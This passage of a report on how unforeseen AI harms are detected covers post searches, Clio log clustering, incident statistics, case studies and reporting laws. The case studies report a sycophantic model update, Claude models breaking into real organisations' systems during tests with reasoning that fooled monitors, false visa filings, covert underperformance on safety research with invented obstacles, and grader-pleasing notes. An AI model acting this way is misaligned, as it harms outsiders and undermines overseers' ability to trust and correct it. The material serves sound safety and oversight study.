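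The warning applies to the Observatory's recent numbers. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 158 incidents for June 2026 and 306 for July. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an automatic entry in its news monitor, treats this as a record. But July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last 32 days of the original study. Unless the Observatory changed its method, incidents returned to their February and March level in July after a quiet June.

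### Comparison with the news databases

Shaffer Shane and colleagues report, without giving a number, that the AI Incident Database had captured only "a small fraction" of their incidents. This is plausible, since the database added 148 incidents of every kind from May to July 2026, according to Atherton, while the Observatory logged 464 of one kind in June and July alone. The OECD's monitor grouped nearly 700 of the study's cases into one record, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

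Part of the gap comes from different inclusion rules. The database's editors require harm or a credible near miss, whereas the study can include an agent ignoring an instruction even if nothing bad follows. Neither source can serve as ground truth for the other, so comparing them can't measure the sensitivity of either. The comparison does show that searching posts finds technical mishaps that reporters have little reason to cover.

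People who post about AI on X tend to be technology professionals and enthusiasts, which helps explain why so many of the incidents involve coding agents. The researchers expect to find more incidents on Reddit and on GitHub, where programmers share code. Those incidents would come mostly from similar people, though, and the published search terms are in English. The search would still miss, for example, a pensioner who gets bad advice from a chatbot in Amharic.

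### Grouping conversations without naming the groups

The second method works on conversations that a company already holds. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to sort conversations with its chatbot, Claude, into groups that nobody named in advance. The models inside the system are now old, but its sequence of steps still illustrates the approach well.

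Clio first has a language model answer a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. In one example from a public dataset, a user asked how to make a father in a modified version of Minecraft. The model summarized this as a request for help creating a father character.

Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. This makes the following total as small as it can manage:

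total = Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, and μᵢ is the centre of the group that contains it. The analyst has to choose the number of groups, k, which may be many thousands, but doesn't have to specify their topics in advance.

Next, a model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description for the group. Clio then collects similar groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down. The Minecraft question went into a group about video game development, whose title did not mention the father.

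For general research, Clio then drops every group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

Clio sorts conversations on common topics well. Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio put 94% of them under the right one. It sorted 84% correctly in a second set about harmful subjects. But the first set had nearly 1,000 conversations per topic, so the test provides little evidence of how well Clio would handle a topic that comes up five times.

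Manual checks found two weaknesses that matter more for novel harms. Summaries of long conversations that covered several topics sometimes left some of them out. When reviewers rejected the title of a group of flagged conversations, it was usually because the title described the type of harm too generally. A new harm could easily go unnoticed under such a title for months.

### What companies have found in their own logs

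Anthropic used Clio to look for "unknown unknowns" after it released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, and again before that year's US elections. The Clio paper names no new kind of harm from either search. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already prohibited.

Clio's clearest successes were in finding patterns that nobody could see in a single conversation. In one large group of conversations, many different accounts requested search engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam. Clio also found coordinated accounts generating explicit role-play, and customers reselling access to Claude. These were new discoveries about existing kinds of abuse.

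Anthropic also used clustering to check its structured metrics. It had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each group with the share that its safety classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, analysts found that the classifiers often missed translations of explicit material and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A company that already has classifiers could do the same with fairly little effort and learn what its indicators miss.

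Companies have also published individual cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue that accompanies an evaluator's risk report from early 2026, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's system cards (the safety documents it issues with new models), three from an OpenAI blog post, and 18 from the evaluator's own tests. Companies shared the other two anonymously. The compilers believe most of the publicly reported cases happened during real use.

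This shows that developers do find strange one-off events in their records and sometimes make them public. But the catalogue covers only one family of behaviour, and its compilers cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. That caution looks justified. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after an alarm about one company's security test in the summer of 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

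### The privacy rule hides small groups

A minimum group size protects people whose conversations are unusual enough to identify them, but it may also hide the first victims of a new harm, because their conversations can be just as unusual.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how to extract private information from the output of systems like Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. Suppose a harm appears in one of every 33,000 conversations, the rate OpenAI's researchers chose as a detection threshold when they replayed real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how many conversations a company must sample for a 95% chance that the harm's group meets that minimum.

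| Minimum group size | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 520,000 |
| 50 | 2.1 million |
| 100 | 3.9 million |

With a minimum of 50, the company needs a sample about 20 times as large. The figures also depend on all the cases landing in one group. If the algorithm splits them evenly between two, the company needs nearly twice as many conversations.

At Clio's prices, sampling two million conversations would cost about $1,000, so a large company can often meet the minimum by sampling more conversations. A larger sample doesn't help with a harm that only ever affects 30 people, however severe it is.

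Other privacy rules remove clues that epidemiologists rely on, such as where patients live or work. Doctors in Wuhan, for example, noticed that many of their pneumonia patients worked at one market. Clio treats information as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15, and it does not support analysis by location. If a chatbot's bad advice were making people ill in one village, Clio's ordinary output would hide the most useful clue, which is that they all live in the same place.

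Anthropic deals with this conflict by switching off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check when it runs Clio for safety purposes. A small number of authorised staff can then see the results and trace them to individual accounts. This seems a reasonable compromise, since restricting access still protects users. But everyone outside the company depends on those few people to recognise a harm and disclose it. Even for safety work, Clio leaves out customers whose agreements require Anthropic to retain none of their data.

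Even without the minimum, Clio would not be good at finding isolated cases. K-means assigns every conversation, however odd, to the nearest centre, so one alarming exchange about a heart drug will probably end up among hundreds of ordinary questions about heart drugs. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. An analyst could partly get around this by reading the conversations farthest from their centres, although most of them would be odd rather than harmful.

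Another problem is that rare harms are hard to find among so many conversations. In the earlier example, a chatbot with 50 million users harms 500 of them a month. If each user has 20 conversations a month and each victim has one harmful one, a random sample of a million conversations would have only a 39% chance of including any of the 500 harmful ones. Processing all billion conversations would cost about $490,000 a month at Clio's prices, which a big company could afford. But with 100 conversations in each group, analysts would have ten million groups to read. They would have to rank the groups, perhaps by how fast they were growing, in which case a harm that grew slowly would stay near the bottom.

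### What happens after the conversation

Chat logs don't record what users do after a conversation. If someone follows a chatbot's advice, skips a medicine and has a stroke a week later, the log contains only the conversation about side effects. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that Clio, their tool for analyzing chat logs, has this limitation.

Many victims never appear in the logs. Someone who loses money in a voice-cloning scam may never have used the product that cloned the voice, so a company searching its chat logs would find no complaint from that person.

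Slow harms are also hard to detect, because Clio summarises each conversation separately. A user who becomes dependent on a chatbot over six months may have hundreds of conversations that each look fine. To notice the change, a company would have to follow the same account over time, which would intrude on users' privacy more than Clio's ordinary output does.

Logs are much more informative about agents because they record what the agents did. None of the agents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so someone routinely checking the records could have caught all 44 cases.

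Public posts can reveal some harms that chat logs miss, because people often write them after discovering the damage, and relatives or bystanders can write them too. Posts alone don't show how common a harm is, but the company can combine them with its usage records to estimate a rate. If 20 people post that an agent wiped their files, the company can divide 20 by the number of sessions that involved deleting files that week to get a rough minimum.

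### Choices made before the search begins

Both designs are less open than they appear. If someone posted a screenshot of a chatbot telling their grandfather to stop taking his heart tablets, with the comment "yikes", the keyword search would find the post. But even if the post passed the first screening, the second model would follow its instructions and score it 0 or 1, because the chatbot's advice was a mistake rather than scheming.

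Those instructions also tell the model to discount posts by users who seem paranoid or who are discussing an AI's consciousness with it. Such posts are poor evidence of scheming, but they may be very good evidence that a chatbot is reinforcing someone's delusions, which is one of the more serious harms people have linked to chatbots. The study did pick up a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot had encouraged paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide, but by then the case had reached the courts and the press.

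Clio has fewer fixed categories, but its opening question has a similar effect. The standard question is what the user wanted. If a user asks for help with a letter to a neighbour and Claude gradually encourages a belief that the neighbour is a spy, an accurate answer is "help writing a letter", and Clio groups the conversation with thousands of others about letters. The harm was in Claude's replies, which the question doesn't cover. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the choice of question controls which conversations are placed close together.

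The simplest remedy is to ask several questions, including some about the assistant's behaviour and at least one as vague as "What in this conversation might worry a careful reader?" Clio costs $49 per 100,000 conversations, of which $45 goes to writing the summaries, so each extra question would add about $45, still far less than paying people to read the conversations.

Anyone searching posts for harms should also check the posts that the search discards. A small random sample won't be enough. If someone read 400 of the 3.2 million posts that the cheap model discarded and found no harms, up to about 24,000 of them could still describe real harms. It would be better to start with discarded posts in which several unconnected people express alarm about the same product in the same week, and to have someone read those without a rubric.

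## Case reports of how unforeseen AI harms came to light

Searching posts or chat logs works best once somebody suspects a problem and can say roughly what to look for. That suspicion can come from people or from automatic monitors, and the best available count of how often each happens covers failures of cloud services. For harms to users and bystanders, the evidence is a small number of individual cases.

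### A count from Microsoft's cloud

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, with an equal number from other cloud services. The 38.3% that Sidhu and colleagues quote comes from this study.

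| | Incidents reported by people | False alarms among people's reports | False alarms among monitors' alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services | 38.3% | 6.6% | 11.0% |
| Other cloud services | 13.7% | 4.8% | 3.8% |

In the generative AI services, people raised fewer false alarms than the monitors did. Disease surveillance usually shows the opposite, but these people were engineers and customers who use the service for work and had a fairly clear idea of what a failure looks like. If the totals include false alarms, removing them raises the people's share slightly, to about 39%.

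The gap between the two kinds of service may exist partly because the generative AI services were newer. Of these, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from older products. Their monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for the other services. The data end in February 2024, so the share could be quite different now.

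In 14.5% of the serious incidents, the service ran normally but produced bad output, such as gibberish or text that a content filter should have blocked. These failures are similar to the harms that concern AI safety teams. Users often reported them, and a monitor that tracks only response times and error codes would miss them.

Reports from people took longer to resolve, though. Staff passed 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with 9.3% of the monitors' alerts, which name the failing service and often link to instructions for fixing it. The study covers only recorded incidents, so the 38.3% is not the share of all incidents that human reporting catches.

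### Five cases and their limits

Five cases since 2023 have enough published detail to compare. Two happened in products the public was using, and three in companies' own testing or internal work.

| Case | Setting | Who noticed | Time from start to detection | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ChatGPT update that flattered users | Deployed | Some testers before release, then users and staff | Three days after release began | Sycophancy tests before release |
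| Delusions and suicides linked to chatbots | Deployed | Families, clinicians and reporters | Unknown, probably months or years | Prevalence estimates and new safety tests |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's security tests | Testing | Staff who searched old records after another company's disclosure | Up to seven months | Real-time monitors and simulated copies of the incidents |
| False forms sent to government websites | Testing | Anthropic, in a review of transcripts | About one to four months | New categories and less live web access |
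| Covertly poor work on safety research | Internal use | OpenAI staff | Unknown | Matched tasks that compare two kinds of work |

Like the outbreak histories, these cases can show that something is possible, such as a harm getting past a particular set of tests, but not how often it happens. In four of the five, the first warning did not come from a metric already in use, and the transcript review that revealed the false forms may have been routine. Even if the five were a random sample of all such harms, that result would be compatible with a true share as low as 34%.

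These cases are not a random sample. Much of the detail comes from what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish about themselves, so a company that publishes nothing contributes no cases and looks safer than both. Companies also rarely write about problems that a metric catches before release, so the cases understate how well metrics work.

Nobody outside the companies knows the total number of such incidents. In August 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. In a second letter, he complained that the company's reply had not addressed the question (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

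### The update that flattered everyone

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and agreed with people's doubts and anger, behavior that AI researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the tests run before the release of a sycophantic model update. Results on the standard sets of test questions looked good. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, but no release test measured sycophancy.

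OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that this update felt slightly off. They weren't checking for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change of tone. OpenAI chose to rely on its metrics over these impressions and released the update.

The user trial was a poor check for this fault. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial then used the same kind of rating as part of its evaluation, so a model that had learned to please people would score well. An independent measure, such as asking people a week later whether the advice was good, would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

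VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints after the update's release that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

This harm was not strictly new. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But that research had not reached the release process, much as a test for dangerous advice might exist in English without anyone having run it in Amharic.

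Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release based on testers' impressions, even when quantitative test results look good. The second change is probably more useful, because the next odd behaviour may not involve sycophancy.

It would help to know how often testers are wrong when they say that a model feels off. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. The testers' warning in April was much more informative if they had misgivings only about that update than if they had misgivings about all five. A company can find out with little effort by writing down each impression before release and checking it a month later.

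### Delusions and suicides linked to chatbots

The flattering update lasted only a few days, but people had been describing a more serious version of the problem for two years.

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported a widow's account of her husband, who had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot. Later that year Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in a journal editorial that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, though he had no cases at that point. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son.

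By mid-2025, many reports were coming in. Journalists at the *New York Times* were getting messages from people who believed that ChatGPT had revealed hidden truths to them, and in June the paper described several users whose conversations had drawn them into delusions. Østergaard, a psychiatrist, was also hearing from chatbot users and worried relatives. People were using a reporter's inbox and a psychiatrist's email address to report this harm, although nobody had set them up for that purpose.

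OpenAI tested its models' answers about suicide before release. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. Their lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's own moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that is right, the software repeatedly detected the danger, but no one acted on the flags. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a problem that a test of one reply at a time would not show.

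Reinforcing a delusion was closer to a novel harm. A user who thinks a chatbot has chosen them for a mission isn't asking for anything forbidden, and the replies may contain no dangerous instructions.

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indications of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The company also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models, 31 months after the Belgian report.

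The estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. A labelling program that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%, which is most of the estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the results considerably.

They also don't show whether chatbots cause psychosis. If 25 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, 800 million users would include about 200,000 new cases annually even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would talk to a chatbot while falling ill, and some would talk about their delusions. The CDC had the same problem with bowel obstructions after the rotavirus vaccine, but it could compare the week after a dose with other weeks. People use chatbots every day, so there is often no unexposed week to compare.

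The clinical evidence has improved since then but remains thin. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors could read the conversations, in which the chatbot encouraged this belief. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

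Østergaard and two colleagues then searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. Illinois took the same approach with its emergency department records once doctors suspected vaping. The Danish search had the same weakness to a greater degree, because it could find a patient only if a clinician had asked about chatbots or the patient had brought them up, and somebody had written it down. So 38 is probably an undercount of patients with such problems, but some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

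The available conversations are sufficient evidence that chatbots have reinforced some people's delusions. It is still unknown how many of those people would have stayed well without the chatbots.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed for months

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside volunteers later traced agent activity to sites that OpenAI had not disclosed.

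Anthropic, a competitor, checked whether anything similar had happened in its own security tests. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23, and the company stopped all such tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, across six of 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the contractor that built the tests had known this.

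The records had been there for months and took a day to search, but the company had no reason to look until it learned of another company's bad news.

Anthropic had been monitoring some of its riskier tests as they ran, but for most it only checked a sample of the records afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling can easily miss something this rare. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six with real targets, and a random 10% a 47% chance. The reviewer would also have had to realise that the target was real.

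The sampling problem disappears when a behaviour is common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on one of the same models, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. A random sample of ten run records would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of the nine.

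An open reporting channel would not have helped much with the three incidents either. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. People can't report a harm they don't know about, so a company that relies on complaints will miss most quiet intrusions.

The first search was also incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a set of runs that the search had skipped. They contained a fourth incident, from January. This was the earliest of the four, and Anthropic found it about seven months later because METR had asked for the records.

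Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known cases is fairly reassuring about this kind of incident, but it is a lenient test. Even if the four were typical, the result would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. They may also be easier to find than the average case, because the searchers already knew what they looked like. Looking for signs of internet access would also miss any harm that happened entirely offline.

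Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed, which shows why an early incident report is better evidence that something happened than of its cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. By September, it had tested how the models behaved when the evidence changed, and it no longer took the models' statements of that belief at face value. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

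Tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic has since simulated the incidents. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying of the four incidents, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The company can now track this rate from one model to the next.

It also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the original incidents. Those that watch and block actions in real time caught them reliably. The monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the environment as a simulation and the monitors treated that as true. WHO made a comparable mistake in 2002 when it asked about a strange pneumonia and accepted normal influenza figures in reply. A monitor that relies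 on a system's own account of events needs another source to check that account against.

### Visa applications from a test

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed another set of problems from its testing and internal use. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of the company's models submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. An Anthropic model also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder.

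Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) attributes the discovery to an internal review of transcripts. By then, the first application had been in the State Department's system for about four months, and the August applications for one to two months. Anthropic told the department on October 8, and the White House responded by declaring such notifications mandatory.

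The department hadn't processed any of the applications. It receives millions a year, and a false one from an AI system arrives on the same form as all the others, so counting applications wouldn't have shown anything odd. The company's records were much more useful because they showed that software had filled in the form during a test.

It is less clear why the applications did not come to light earlier, since Anthropic had published the results of its 481-million-record search on September 9. The search may not have covered those runs, or may have excluded them as minor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these cases as significantly less severe than the break-ins. They did less damage, but a search that keeps only the worst examples of a known problem is likely to discard a milder problem of a different kind, which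 may be new.

Anthropic's report sorts its findings into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Few people would have listed this as an AI risk a year earlier. Now that the category exists, the company can count such cases. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic switched off some live web access and added oversight, which should reduce such cases but doesn't measure how often they occur.

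### Poor work that looked like ordinary failure

The last case happened inside OpenAI, where researchers were using GPT-6 Astra to help with safety research. Staff noticed that it sometimes abandoned working solutions or described obstacles that did not exist. The company's monitors mostly missed this behavior.

OpenAI reported the problem on November 4, 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. To measure it, researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16% in the capability tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

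A success rate would have been a poor way to detect the problem, because the model failed on most items under both descriptions and its failure rate rose only from 84% to 90%. If the items were independent, researchers would need about 490 of them under each description for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. They would also have to think of making the comparison. The staff who raised the problem had a different kind of evidence, since a person who watches a colleague throw away a working solution doesn't need a large sample to find it strange.

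On the other hand, staff impressions could not have established that the type of research mattered, because people who work on safety see mostly safety tasks and any model abandons good ideas now and then. The matched tasks showed that it did matter. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, but OpenAI couldn't identify exactly what had caused it.

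In February 2026, while Anthropic was training its Mythos Preview model, the model began leaving notes in its code for "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic described this as a sign that the model was learning to please whoever graded its work. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. It caught the problem very quickly compared with the other cases, and no member of the public was exposed.

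### When a metric noticed first

Predefined metrics do catch problems before people, and two examples come from the same sources as the cases above.

Chen and colleagues describe a monitor at Microsoft that raises an alert if more than 4% of a service's calls to other services fail within an hour. When it raised one for an AI service, the attached information pointed to an application whose security keys had expired, and an engineer could start on the right fix at once. Expired keys are a familiar fault with a clear measure and a known normal level, so people had little to add to the alert.

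The other example comes from one of the break-ins, in which the model published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Anthropic reports that PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic learned what its model had done only when it reviewed its records in July.

The security system could detect the package because it looked for malicious packages regardless of who made them, so the harm was of a known kind even though its source was new. Still, 15 real systems installed the package in the hour before it was removed, and the removal did not lead anyone to the AI company responsible. To reach the company, someone at PyPI would have needed a reason to suspect an AI test and a contact address.

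People can also fail to act on a correct metric. Anthropic uses automatic monitors to check its training tasks for faults, such as tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. By spring 2026, it was creating tasks faster than its staff could review the flagged ones. During a month-long freeze that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. Reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

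The company is now making it harder to dismiss a flag. If most flags are wrong, though, the stricter rules will lengthen the queue, and hurried reviewers are likely to make the same mistake again.

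## Reporting laws tested against known incidents

In three of the five cases just described, the public learned what happened because a company chose to disclose it. Lawmakers have begun to require such reports. Each law has a trigger that, like a case definition, determines which events a company must report.

### Who must report what, and by when

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but not of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues explain that serious incidents are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

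Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must report to the AI Office without undue delay, as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Act originally scheduled its main rules for most high-risk systems to start in August 2026 too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They include the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, so Article 73 covers few systems until they take effect.

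In the United States the duties come from the states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
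- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Read literally, the word "foreseeable" excludes a disaster that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, although such a disaster might still qualify as a loss of control.

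*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 for general-purpose models, later for high-risk systems | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Who reports | Suppliers of high-risk systems and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
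| Deadline | Article 73: 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise. Article 55: without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authorities (Article 73) or the AI Office (Article 55) | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency |

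The New York details come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final text. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes an earlier version, which required developers to report whenever they reasonably believed an incident had occurred, even without proof.

### Routes for the public and for employees

SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state. The report must include the date, a short description, whether the developer was using the model internally, and why the incident qualifies. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same four items.

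California's channel for public reports is far from open. A woman whose brother has come to believe that a chatbot is sending him messages from God would have to explain how this meets a definition written for stolen model weights and mass casualties. California's office must review reports from developers, but the law lets it choose whether to review those from the public. Illinois has adopted the same definition, so any public form built on it would have the same limit.

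SB 53 also contains a more open route. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a way for people to contact the company. The law does not restrict what people can write about, but it does not require anyone to read the messages, count them or pass them on.

California protects employees somewhat better. Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the authorities about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and developers can't punish them for it. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates on the report's progress. The updates are a good idea, because the herders in Ethiopia were disappointed when nobody acted on their reports of sick camels. But these rules would not have covered the concern of the OpenAI testers who thought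 a new model felt slightly off. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

New York's legislators dropped the original RAISE bill's whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. IRMI notes that people who suffer harm also cannot sue under the act. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, and EU whistleblower law protects employees who report one. Someone who has suffered an unfamiliar harm would therefore first have to suspect that a company had broken a rule.

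### Federal steps since October 2026

The US government has mostly relied on pressure and voluntary guidance. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications its model had filed, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. But the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. In late November, Fischer and Presta wrote that there was still no federal law clearly requiring companies to report AI breakouts.

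The White House's AI task force adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

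The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. Hoefer (2026) describes them in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, weakening the limits or oversight its operator relies on. An event can count even if nobody outside the company was harmed, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into acting. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The guidance gives companies a way to share both kinds of event with the agencies.

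The task force had warned companies in October about the consequences of late reports, but in November it proposed leniency for those that came forward. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith. Accounts differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, while 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an incentive for AI developers. In either case, leniency from federal agencies would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

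Congress could replace much of the existing reporting law. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a bill called FRONTIER that would require incident reports and independent audits and override state law in three areas.

### Four incidents and three definitions

The table applies the EU, state and federal definitions to three of the earlier cases and to the visa applications, a near miss because the State Department processed none of them. Some of these events happened before the laws took effect, so the table shows whether each event fits the wording of the definitions, not whether a company broke the law.

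| Incident | EU "serious incident" | State "critical safety incident" | Federal "control incident" (voluntary) |
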